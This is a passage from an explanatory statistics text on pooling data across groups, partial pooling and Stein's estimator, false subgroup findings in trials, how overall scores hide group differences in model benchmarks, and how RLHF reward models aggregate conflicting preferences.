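If two groups have slopes of 1 and 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25, the loss from using one shared slope is 0.0025, and separate slopes predict better only with more than about 50 people in each group. When the slopes are +1 and −1, as in the office with music, a handful of people is enough. But if a model has 20 coefficients and the loss from sharing them is still only 0.0025, each group needs about 1,000 people before separate models predict better.

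In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated how much predictions vary when models are fitted to few cases. They drew 1,000 samples from one population, fitted a model to each, and applied all the models to the same people. One predictor mattered and ten were irrelevant. With 100 people per sample, someone whose true risk was about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%, depending on the sample. With 5,000 people per sample, the estimates for such a person stayed within about 10 percentage points of the true risk. A hospital that split 5,000 patients among 50 separate models would have only about 100 patients per model, so its predictions would have the larger errors.

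### Partial pooling

The district doesn't have to choose between the two averages. It can give a school's own average a weight of w and the district average a weight of 1 − w, which is called partial pooling. The expected squared error is then

$$\frac{w^2}{n} + 0.04\,(1-w)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 1/n} = \frac{n}{n+25},$$

where 25 is the variance within schools divided by the variance between them. With this weight, the expected squared error is 1/(n + 25), which is lower than the error of either average alone.

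| Pupils tested | Weight on school's own average | Error, own average | Error, district average | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 94% | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.0024 |

At 25 pupils, partial pooling has half the error of either a single pooled model or separate models. It behaves almost like the pooled model when there are very few pupils and almost like separate models when there are many.

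Partial pooling moves estimates for groups with less data further towards the average, which can change the groups' ranking. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) estimated how common toxoplasmosis, an infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above what was expected from the city's residents' ages, but its standard error was 30 points. Partial pooling reduced this estimate to 3.5% above expectation. The next city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19% and it moved into first place.

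Researchers have to estimate the variance between groups before they can choose the weights. The observed group averages vary more than the true ones because they also contain chance error. One simple method therefore subtracts the variance due to error from the observed variance. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) gives an example with 92 teacher-training programmes in Texas. Judged by the reading scores of their teachers' pupils, the best and worst programmes seemed to differ from the average by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. After subtracting the variance due to error, von Hippel and Schuetze estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was only 0.02. Partial pooling then moved every estimate to within 0.02 of the average. The data covered more than 200,000 pupils, but half of the programmes had fewer than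 30 teachers each.

### Stein's result

Partial pooling can reduce the expected total error even when the groups don't resemble one another. The statistician Charles Stein proved this in the 1950s for estimating three or more averages at once, when each observed average has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. Moving all the observed averages towards some fixed guess by the right amount gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true averages are.

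Willard James and Stein published a simple formula in 1961. If there are k observed averages $X_i$ and the guess is m, the estimate for group i is

$$m + \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i - m), \qquad S = \sum_i (X_i - m)^2.$$

If the guess is poor or the groups are very different, S is large and the estimates hardly move. They move a lot when the true averages lie close to the guess, because S is then small. When the true averages vary around m with variance τ², the multiplier is approximately τ²/(τ² + 1), the partial pooling weight. The formula therefore does partial pooling with a weight estimated from the data.

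Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits per at-bat) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. After transforming the early averages so that their chance errors had a variance of about 1, they moved each one 79% of the way towards the mean for all 18 players. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 players. Predicting the group mean for every player would have given a total of about 5.7, so most of the gain came from ignoring the differences between the players' early averages.

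The guarantee covers only the total error across players. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter. His early average was 0.400, and he averaged 0.346 afterwards. The formula predicted 0.290, slightly further off than his early average. In the worst case, the expected squared error for one unusual player is 4.6 times as large as without the formula. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far the formula could move any estimate from the player's early average. This gave 0.351 for Clemente but raised the total error to about 5.8. Like a pooled model, partial pooling can improve predictions for most groups while making them worse for an unusual one.

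### Adding groups to a shared model

A shared model can also include group membership as a predictor. Let g be 0 for people in group A and 1 for people in group B. In the model

$$y = a + bx + cg + d\,gx,$$

c lets the groups have different averages at x = 0, and d lets them have different slopes. The product gx is called an interaction. The slope is b in group A and b + d in group B.

A shared model that includes every interaction with group fits the same lines as two separate models, so it needs just as much data. Sharing helps only if some coefficients are the same for both groups, or if partial pooling shrinks the differences between the groups' coefficients towards zero.

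This approach fails if nobody has recorded the relevant groups. It can also run short of data, since 20 predictors and 10 grouping attributes allow 200 such interactions, before counting combinations of attributes. And if a new group has no data, the model can't estimate how it differs from the others.

### Models that infer the groups

When the data don't record each person's group, a mixture model can estimate it. A typical program starts with a guess at each group's line and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group. It then refits the lines using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A program recovered the two slopes in the film ratings this way.

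The program can settle on a poor answer, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. They must also choose the number of groups. *Individual heterogeneity*, a chapter on estimating the size of animal populations, recommends comparing how well models with different numbers of groups fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, but warns that few datasets can support more than two groups.

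The groups a mixture model finds may not be real types. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it may take two of them to describe a lopsided distribution, even if there is only one kind of person. The chapter's answer to whether the classes in such models have biological reality is "Probably not". In one of its examples, a model of trapped snowshoe hares put 97% in one class and 3% in another that was about eight times as easy to catch, but the plausible range for the smaller class's share ran from 0.4% to 15%. In another, two classes described data on house mice much better than one did, but the estimated population density barely changed, from 1,292 to 1,285.

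Even when the classes are real, they improve predictions for a new person only if there is evidence of which class that person belongs to. Past outcomes often provide it. Suppose a commuter who lives 8 km from work took 31 minutes yesterday. At that distance, cyclists average 32 minutes and drivers 13, so this person almost certainly cycles. If they move to a home 12 km away, the best prediction is about 48 minutes, rather than the 32.5 minutes predicted by a model that averages over both classes. But cyclists and drivers who live 1.7 km away both take about 7 minutes, so a past trip from there would not show which class the person belongs to.

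A flexible model, such as a neural network, can learn to make this kind of inference without being given a list of groups. It needs enough training examples from each group and informative context about each new case. Its predictions can be badly wrong if the context comes from the wrong group, as the language models' predictions were when they used another group's examples to predict students' grades.

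### Predicting depression and anxiety in Japan

*Heterogeneous pathways to depressive and anxiety disorders* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared model with separate models for groups found by a computer. It used a survey of 15,897 Japanese adults who showed no signs of depression or an anxiety disorder in summer 2020. Six months later, 6.2% scored above the cutoff on a short questionnaire that screens for both.

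The researchers sorted people into five clusters by how similar their answers were on 169 measures of health, work, family and habits. They then trained one model on everybody and a separate one on each cluster. All the models were random forests, which average many decision trees and can learn interactions without having them specified in advance.

Over the whole sample, the shared model had an AUC of 0.871 and the cluster models together had 0.855. The two approaches did about equally well in four of the clusters. The remaining cluster consisted of 104 working parents with heavy demands at work and at home, 30% of whom later screened positive. Its own model had an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.643 for the shared model in the same cluster.

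That result is consistent with hedging, since alcohol dependence and the burdens of work and parenting were important predictors in this cluster but counted for little in the shared model, which mostly reflected the larger clusters. However, the cluster contained only 31 positive cases, and the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.70 to 0.88 and 0.52 to 0.76). Chen and colleagues also seem to have tuned each model's settings on the same cross-validation results they reported. This tends to inflate scores, especially in small samples, and only the cluster's own model was tuned to those 104 people alone.

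Despite its better AUC, the cluster model caught fewer cases than the shared model at the chosen thresholds. It flagged 23 people, 17 of them correctly, while the shared model flagged 58 and caught 24 of the 31 cases. A screening service that mainly wanted to avoid missing anyone might prefer the shared model. Nobody has yet tested the five clusters in another population, and the Covid-19 pandemic may have shaped them, since the survey took place during it.

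### The search for people who respond differently

Choosing a treatment for each person makes sense only if the treatment's effect varies between people, not just their risks. Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, urged psychologists to look for such variation. He argued that the treatment with the best average result is rarely best for everyone, and that teaching methods should suit pupils' patterns of aptitude.

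By 1975, Cronbach had largely given up hope of finding reliable rules of this kind. Similar studies kept finding different interactions, and he compared the search to a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". Each interaction might depend on a third factor, whose effect might depend on a fourth, and there were soon more possible combinations than the data could test.

Von Hippel and Schuetze describe seven decades of disappointing results since Cronbach's first address. In four large projects that repeated published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, about half of the average effects replicated, but only one in five interactions did. A review of clinical trials found 117 claims of subgroup effects in their abstracts. Researchers had tried to replicate only five, and all five attempts failed. The median interaction in psychology is only about 0.05 standard deviations.

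One reason for this record is that interactions are hard to detect. In a trial with N people, half of them treated, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. Each of two equal subgroups has half as many people, so the standard error of the difference between their effects is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

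Small studies also produce a larger share of false findings. According to a study that von Hippel and Schuetze cite, a typical psychology experiment has an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose researchers test five nonexistent interactions for every real one of that size, and count results as significant at the 5% level. For each real interaction tested, they will average 0.18 true findings and 0.25 false ones, so 58% of their significant interactions will be false.

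The proper way to check whether an effect differs between two groups is to test whether the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. A common mistake is to estimate the effect in each group separately and compare which results are significant. In Project STAR, an experiment in 79 Tennessee schools, small kindergarten classes raised reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations among Black pupils and 0.15 among white pupils. Many researchers concluded that small classes helped Black pupils more, but when von Hippel and Schuetze tested the interaction, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Later class-size reductions in California and Florida showed no larger effect for Black pupils.

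A nonsignificant interaction doesn't prove that the effects are equal, though. The Tennessee figures are compatible with anything from a slightly smaller effect among Black pupils to one that is 0.4 standard deviations larger. Partial pooling suits this situation because it would move the two estimates towards each other without making them identical.

### Aspirin and star signs

A famous warning about false subgroups comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988), which tested treatments for suspected heart attacks. The researchers randomly assigned 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals to a month of aspirin or placebo, and also to streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, or placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% on placebo, a 23% reduction in the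 odds of death.

According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, editors at the *Lancet* wanted to publish a table of results for different kinds of patients. The researchers agreed, provided the first line showed results by star sign. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin appeared slightly harmful. Under the other ten signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo.

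An interaction test alone wouldn't have shown that this was a fluke. The two effects are about three standard errors apart, which would normally be strong evidence of a difference (p of roughly 0.002). But there are 66 ways to pick two star signs out of 12, and the researchers picked these two because of their results. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible comparisons, raises it above 0.1.

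An earlier trial, ISIS-1, shows how unstable such findings are. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by the breast cancer research collaboration EBCTCG, reports that the heart drug atenolol seemed to reduce deaths in the first two days by 71% among Leos. The reduction averaged 24% across the other signs and was not significant for any one of them. Over the first week as a whole, only Scorpios showed a significant reduction in deaths.

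The ISIS-2 group argued that the overall result was the best estimate for every star sign. They expected the effect to vary in size between biological subgroups, but usually not in direction. They recommended giving the overall result more weight than a subgroup's own data when there is little evidence of real variation between subgroups, and cited an article by Efron and Morris on Stein's result.

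This advice also applied to a more plausible subgroup. Aspirin didn't seem to reduce deaths among patients who had already had a heart attack, and the contrast with other patients was about as strong as the one between star signs. But 38 of the 1,454 such patients on aspirin had another heart attack, compared with 66 of the 1,483 on placebo, and longer trials had found that aspirin prevented deaths after a heart attack. Withholding aspirin from these patients because of the subgroup result would probably have led to more deaths.

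Researchers can guard against false subgroups by pre-specifying them, which means recording which groups they will compare, and why, before they see the results. They can then correct for every planned test, including those that find nothing. Starting from a plausible mechanism also helps, because researchers can make fewer comparisons and predict which group should benefit more. Pre-specification can't reveal an unexpected difference, but researchers who notice one in one dataset can plan to test for it in another.

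Even a real interaction may depend on the scale. Suppose a training programme raises one group's average pay from \$20,000 to \$30,000 and another's from \$30,000 to \$40,000. The effect is \$10,000 for both groups, but that is a 50% increase for the first and 33% for the second. Von Hippel and Schuetze recommend checking whether an interaction appears on every reasonable scale.

### Differences that held up

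The same heart trial found a more credible difference. Streptokinase dissolves clots, so doctors expected it to help more if patients received it early, and the researchers had named this comparison in advance as their most important secondary analysis. The drug reduced the odds of death by 35% among patients who entered the trial within four hours of their first pain, 16% at 5 to 12 hours, and 21% at 13 to 24 hours. When the researchers combined their data with those of other trials, the reduction was 31% within three hours and 14% after more than six (p < 0.02 for the difference). The drug still seemed to help late patients, so a pooled model would have led to the right decision for both groups, though it would have overstated the benefit for the late group.

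Differences between people matter more when a treatment helps only a small group. Lithium does nothing for about 99% of people and can be toxic, but roughly two thirds of those with bipolar disorder benefit from it. A trial in the general population would show almost no average benefit, which would hide the benefit to this group. Von Hippel and Schuetze point out that when an average effect is close to zero, either few people benefit, the benefit is small, or the treatment harms others. They think large hidden benefits are rare, since replication studies in psychology have found less variation where the average effect was small.

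Several small and medium-sized studies, some randomised, found that lessons in phonics (matching letters to sounds) mainly help children who haven't yet mastered it. The researchers developed a test to choose the right mix of reading activities for each child. But one large observational study found no such difference between children.

Medicine has stronger cases, such as gefitinib for lung cancer. The drug targets EGFR, so there was a clear reason to expect its effect to depend on the EGFR mutation. Such cases still cover a minority of patients. By one 2018 estimate, fewer than 7% of people with cancer could benefit from the genetically matched drugs then available.

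## Can one overall test score hide or reverse differences between groups?

An overall test score can hide differences between groups, because a gain in a large group can outweigh a loss in a small one. It can also reverse them, giving the lower overall score to the model that does better in every group. A reversal can happen only if the models are tested on different mixes of cases or if the score isn't an average over cases.

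### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose a company tests three speech-recognition models on the same 1,000 recordings. Speakers with the most common accent made 800 of them, speakers with a second accent made 150, and speakers with a third made 50. The table shows the share of recordings that each model transcribes correctly.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accent (800 recordings) | 95% | 88% | 80% |
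| Second accent (150) | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Third accent (50) | 60% | 62% | 74% |
| **Every recording counts equally** | 89.5% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| **Every accent counts equally** | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| **Only the worst accent counts** | 60% | 62% | 74% |

Each model comes first under one of the three rules, which suit different purposes:

- Counting every recording equally estimates how often the model will be right about the next recording, provided that future speakers have the same mix of accents as the test.
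- Counting every accent equally estimates how well the model does on an accent picked at random. This makes sense when the group sizes are an accident of how someone collected the test.
- The worst-group score is the accuracy that every group gets or exceeds. It suits a service that has to work for everybody, but it gives no credit for improvements in the other groups.

The choice also matters when fitting models. In the 70/30 office, either counting the two groups equally or minimising the worst group's error would change the slope from the least-squares value of 0.4 to 0 and give both groups the same error.

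### When the better model must win

If two models take the same test and accuracy is the measure, a model that wins in every group also wins overall. Let group g contain $n_g$ of the N cases, and let the models' accuracies in that group be $a_g$ and $b_g$. The difference between their overall accuracies is

$$A - B = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,(a_g - b_g).$$

The weights are positive and the same for both models. If the first model is ahead in every group, every term in the sum is positive, so it is also ahead overall.

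The same proof works when every group counts equally, because only the weights change. The first model also has the higher worst-group score. In the group where it scores lowest, it still beats the second model, and the second model's score there is at least as high as that model's own lowest score. Mean squared error and log loss are also averages over cases, so a model that does better on either measure in every group also does better on it overall.

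The proof doesn't help when each model does better than the other in some groups. Model X beats model Y by 2.5 points overall, although it does worse on two of the three accents.

### When the models face different mixes

Suppose model A answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, while model B manages 85% and 35%. If 80% of A's questions are hard and 80% of B's are easy, their overall scores are

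$$A: 0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 50\%, \qquad B: 0.8 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 35\% = 75\%.$$

The better model scores 25 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox with questions in place of patients, and it can easily happen outside a fixed test. For example, a hospital might send its hardest scans to the model it trusts most, and then find that this model makes the most mistakes. Scoring both models on the same mix of questions fixes the problem. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, A gets 65% and B gets 60%.

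### When the score isn't an average over cases

Accuracy is a poor measure when positive cases are rare, since a model that never raises an alarm will nearly always be right. Researchers often use F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{positives flagged}}{\text{all cases flagged} + \text{all positives}}.$$

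In the next example, both models take the same test, with 100 positive cases in each group.

| | A: positives among flagged cases | A: F1 | B: positives among flagged cases | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 of 300 | 0.25 | 11 of 11 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 88 of 100 | 0.88 |
| Both | 140 of 400 | 0.47 | 99 of 111 | 0.64 |

Model A has a higher F1 than model B in both groups but a lower F1 overall. The pooled F1 is a weighted average of the group values, but each group's weight is the number of cases flagged plus the number of positives, so the weights can differ between models even on the same test. Model A flags 300 cases in group 1, where it does badly, so that group gets two thirds of the weight in A's pooled score. Model B flags only 11 cases there, so the group gets 36% of the weight in B's score.

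Both results are correct. A finds 140 of the 200 positive cases and raises 260 false alarms, while B finds 99 and raises 12. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Comparisons based on AUC can also reverse when groups are pooled. Pooling adds pairs with a positive case from one group and a negative case from another, and a model may rank these pairs badly even if it ranks cases within each group well.

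This problem arose when some researchers who wanted language models with a high F1 on the whole dataset trained them on the average of F1 scores calculated for single cases. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, named the gap between the two measures "Simpson's bias". With the usual adjustment to avoid dividing by zero, every correct answer on a single case scores 1 and every wrong answer scores the same lower amount. The average therefore rises and falls with accuracy and loses the advantage of F1.

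Yuan and colleagues tested this on two tasks in recognising paraphrases and one in finding names in text. Models trained on the averaged score scored 0.5 to 3.5 F1 points lower than models trained on ordinary log loss. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to any score that divides one total by another.

### A pooled score higher than every group's score

The pooled correlation can be higher than the correlation in any group, because a correlation isn't an average over cases either. *Enhancing alfalfa breeding through genomic prediction with exotic germplasm resources* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) predicted the traits of 780 alfalfa plants from 3,756 genetic markers. Four groups of plants had ancestors from different parts of Europe and Asia, and a fifth consisted of American commercial varieties. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual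 values for plants left out of training.

| Trait | Within single groups | All plants together |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Growth habit (how upright the plant is) | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Vigour | −0.01 to 0.47 | 0.41 |

The researchers trained the pooled model on about 620 plants and each single-group model on between 73 and 144. The smaller training sets could therefore explain the lower scores within groups, but two results suggest that they explain little of the gap for height. When the researchers trained a pooled model on only a tenth of each group, fewer than 80 plants in all, its correlation across all the groups was still 0.62. When they trained on 600 or more plants from all five groups but scored the predictions within each group separately, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.54.

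Most of the gap comes from differences between the groups' averages. Plants from Siberia and Mongolia averaged 27 cm in height, while those from the Balkans, Turkey and the Black Sea region averaged 47 cm. Group averages account for about 41% of the variance in height. A model that predicted the group average for every plant would therefore have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, without distinguishing between any two plants in the same group. If a model knows the averages and also achieves a correlation of 0.45 within each group, its pooled correlation can reach

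$$\sqrt{0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.45^2} \approx 0.73,$$

which matches the observed figure. For vigour, the averages account for only about 15% of the variance, and there the Central Asian group's own correlation of 0.47 was higher than the pooled one.

The pooled figure is the relevant one for a breeder choosing among all 780 plants, but a breeder who wants the tallest Central Asian plants should expect a correlation of about 0.3. The high pooled score also doesn't show that pooling the training data helped any particular group. For height in Central Asian plants, a model trained on about 124 plants from that group had a correlation of 0.34, while a model trained on about 625 plants, 78 of them Central Asian, had 0.28. For plants from northeastern Europe, the two approaches were about equal (0.53 and 0.54).

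### Rankings of language models

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. All the models answer the same questions, but if two models have different strengths, changing the mix of questions can reverse their ranking.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 questions, each labelled by subject and required skill. The researchers ran 15 openly available models on 32,954 of the English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between science and the art and sports category. This count includes near ties, where chance alone could change the order. However, models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.2 points, but the median was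 4.7 points when each pair's differences were measured by subject and then averaged.

Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same general ability can contain very different mixes of subjects. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers to their own prompts, but more than half of those in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Researchers built many 1,000-question tests using four different mixes, including Chatbot Arena's. A model's average score varied by 3.4 points across the four mixes in English and by 5.0 points in Korean.

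The mix of questions can also change which model a developer should choose. For a legal chatbot, the researchers selected English questions that combined legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers. The model that ranked second on a general mix of subjects ranked first on these questions. All 15 models are well behind today's best, so the rankings themselves matter little now.

Human preferences show similar differences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models won head-to-head comparisons on different kinds of prompts. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. The model minimax-m1 won 138 of its 168 decided comparisons in mathematics, far more than its win rate elsewhere would predict. This was the most extreme of many results, but the difference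 was more than eight standard errors, too large to be explained by selection alone. Such strengths have little effect on an overall ranking when few prompts call for them.

### Measuring how even the scores are

A table of scores for every subject is hard to compare across dozens of models and benchmarks. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number called Harmony, which indicates how well the overall score represents the scores in the different parts of a benchmark. They first group the questions, usually by how similar the model's predicted answers are. If group g has a share $w_g$ of the questions and a score of $s_g$, and the overall score is μ, then

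$$K_g = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_g-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right], \qquad p_g = \frac{w_g K_g}{\sum_h w_h K_h}, \qquad \text{Harmony} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_g p_g \log p_g,$$

where k is the number of groups. $K_g$ is close to 1 for groups that score near the overall average and close to 0 for groups far from it. Harmony is the entropy of the resulting shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if all the groups are the same size and have the same score, and it falls if a few groups dominate the benchmark or if many scores are far from the average.

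Harmony varied widely across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. Removing questions that closely resembled others barely changed the models' accuracy on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, but often changed it significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. A better overall score didn't guarantee more even performance. On a test of following instructions, the model Qwen3-8B scored 80.1% and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 76.3%, but the smaller model had slightly higher Harmony (0.818 compared with 0.799).

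Harmony is a poor measure of how much worse some groups fare, because the constant b, which sets what distance from the average counts as far, grows with the typical spread of the group scores. Suppose one model scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four equal groups, and another scores 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%. Both have a Harmony of 0.93, although the gap between the best and worst groups is 30 points for the first model and 6 for the second. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to supplement group scores, and this example shows why it can't replace them.

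### Gains that hide losses

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found losses that appeared only when they split the results. They trained three small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, to avoid gender stereotypes, then checked whether the training had affected other kinds of stereotype. They used BBQ, a benchmark in which half of the questions are ambiguous and the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a question might say only that one preschool teacher is a man and another is a woman, then ask which of them is the good one. The other half provide enough information to answer.

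Overall accuracy rose for every model on every kind of stereotype. The next table shows what happened on questions about physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Answerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% to 78% | 47% to 72% | 69% to 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% to 43% | 68% to 88% | 63% to 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% to 86% | 67% to 76% | 77% to 81% |

After training, Llama got 113 fewer of the ambiguous questions right and 165 more of the answerable ones, so its overall score rose. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell for disability and sexual orientation. Even a score for the ambiguous questions alone would have hidden these losses if it averaged over the kinds of stereotype, because every model's average accuracy on those questions rose by about 3 or 4 points.

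Paraschou and colleagues compare this result to Simpson's paradox, but the two halves moved in opposite directions, as in the lung cancer trial, so they had no shared trend to reverse. A full reversal was impossible for Qwen because it answered the same questions about appearance before and after training.

The size of Mistral's decline depends on how we count invalid answers. Before training, it gave no valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions about appearance, compared with one afterwards, and the published percentages leave these out. If we count them as wrong, its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by about 8 points instead of 11. Qwen's small decline is the least certain of the three because some of its significance tests contain errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611.

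The results don't show that the models became more prejudiced about appearance. A model that had become more likely to name someone, whether or not the name fit the stereotype, would also do worse on ambiguous questions and better on answerable ones. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because naming either person counts as wrong when the question is ambiguous. To find out, researchers would need to check how often the wrong answers matched the stereotype.

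### Reporting results by group

Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results, to avoid false differences like those between star signs in the aspirin trial. Groups based on the model's own answers, like those typically used for Harmony, are useful for exploring. If researchers find a weakness in one of these groups, they should check it on new questions.

The report should also give the size of each group. In the physics results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B scores higher than Qwen3-4B overall (69.6% to 58.8%) but lower on electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). Electromagnetism's share of the test implies that it has only six questions, so the larger model answered four correctly and the smaller model five. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a language model predict people's incomes from prompts rephrased in the styles of four demographic groups.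 Its accuracy ranged from 60% for Black women's style to 75% for Black men's. All four accuracies are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 prompts per group. In that case, the gap is only three correct answers, 12 compared with 15.

Each group's score needs a margin of error, especially the worst one. In the speech example, model Z's accuracy of 74% on the third accent comes from 50 recordings, so its 95% interval runs from about 62% to 86%. Picking out the lowest score also introduces a bias, because that score is often low partly by chance. If a model were right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, with 50 cases per group, its worst-group score would still be about 71% on average. Similarly, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and recommends repeatedly resampling the test questions to estimate how securely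 each model holds its rank.

When two models are tested on the same questions, the margin of error should be calculated for the difference between their scores. Suppose each gets about 80% of 1,000 questions right. On 30 questions only the first is right, and on 12 only the second is, so the difference is 1.8 points. If we treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference would also be about 1.8 points, and the difference would look like chance. But the models are both right or both wrong on the other 958 questions, so only the 42 help show which is better. Using only those gives a standard error of about 0.65 points, which makes the difference statistically significant. Doing the same calculation within each group makes it easier to detect a loss that the overall score hides.

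Finally, the report should state the intended mix, meaning each group's share of the people or tasks that the model will serve. If these shares are $q_g$, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_g q_g\,s_g.$$

Suppose the company plans to sell its speech recogniser in a region where 30% of people have the first accent, 60% the second and 10% the third. Model X's expected accuracy falls from 89.5% to 76.5%, while model Y's barely changes, from 87.0% to 86.6%, so Y becomes the better choice. The estimate for Y is less certain, with a margin of about 3.3 points either way instead of 2.1, because it now depends mostly on the 150 recordings of the second accent. It also assumes that Y does as well on each accent in the new region as it did in the test, which may be false if, say, the speakers there are older or the rooms are noisier.

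## What if the model must represent people who disagree?

A recording has one correct transcript, so a speech recogniser could in principle be right for every group. Language models also get questions on which people's preferences or beliefs differ, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars. No single answer to such a question suits everyone, however good the model is.

### Fitting one reward to everyone

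Developers usually tune language models on people's choices between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that people can't give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common method, developers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores answers. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original.

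The reward model typically assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer a over answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers choose the scores r by maximum likelihood, as if one slightly inconsistent person had made all the choices.

Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The table shows how much each group values each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

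| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If people always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted score for A is therefore higher than the score for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the majority cared strongly and the minority hardly at all, or if there were no groups and each person chose A 60% of the time. The scores reflect how often A won, but not how much the choice mattered to people or whether the same people kept losing.

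Tuning can then make the model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority prefers. A common version of RLHF subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model. Tuning then multiplies the original model's odds of giving A over B by $e^{0.41/\lambda}$, where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the original model gave both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the tuned model gives A 98% of the time.

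The choices do carry some information about strength of feeling if people who hardly care choose less consistently. Suppose someone who values one answer d more than the other chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where a higher β means more consistent choices. When β is 5, the majority choose A only 62% of the time, while the minority almost always choose B. A wins 38% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. When β is 20, A wins 53% of comparisons and again gets the higher score.

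### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on data that omit something affecting people's choices. They proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, such a model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another.

Under this rule, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose there is also an answer C, which both groups like least.

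| Borda count | Everyone is honest | Minority pretends to prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

By pretending to like A least, the minority gets B ranked first. B would also rank first if the minority really did like A least, even though 60% of users prefer A to B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared them with. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a newer fitting method, Median-of-MLEs, that leaves people little to gain from misreporting their preferences.

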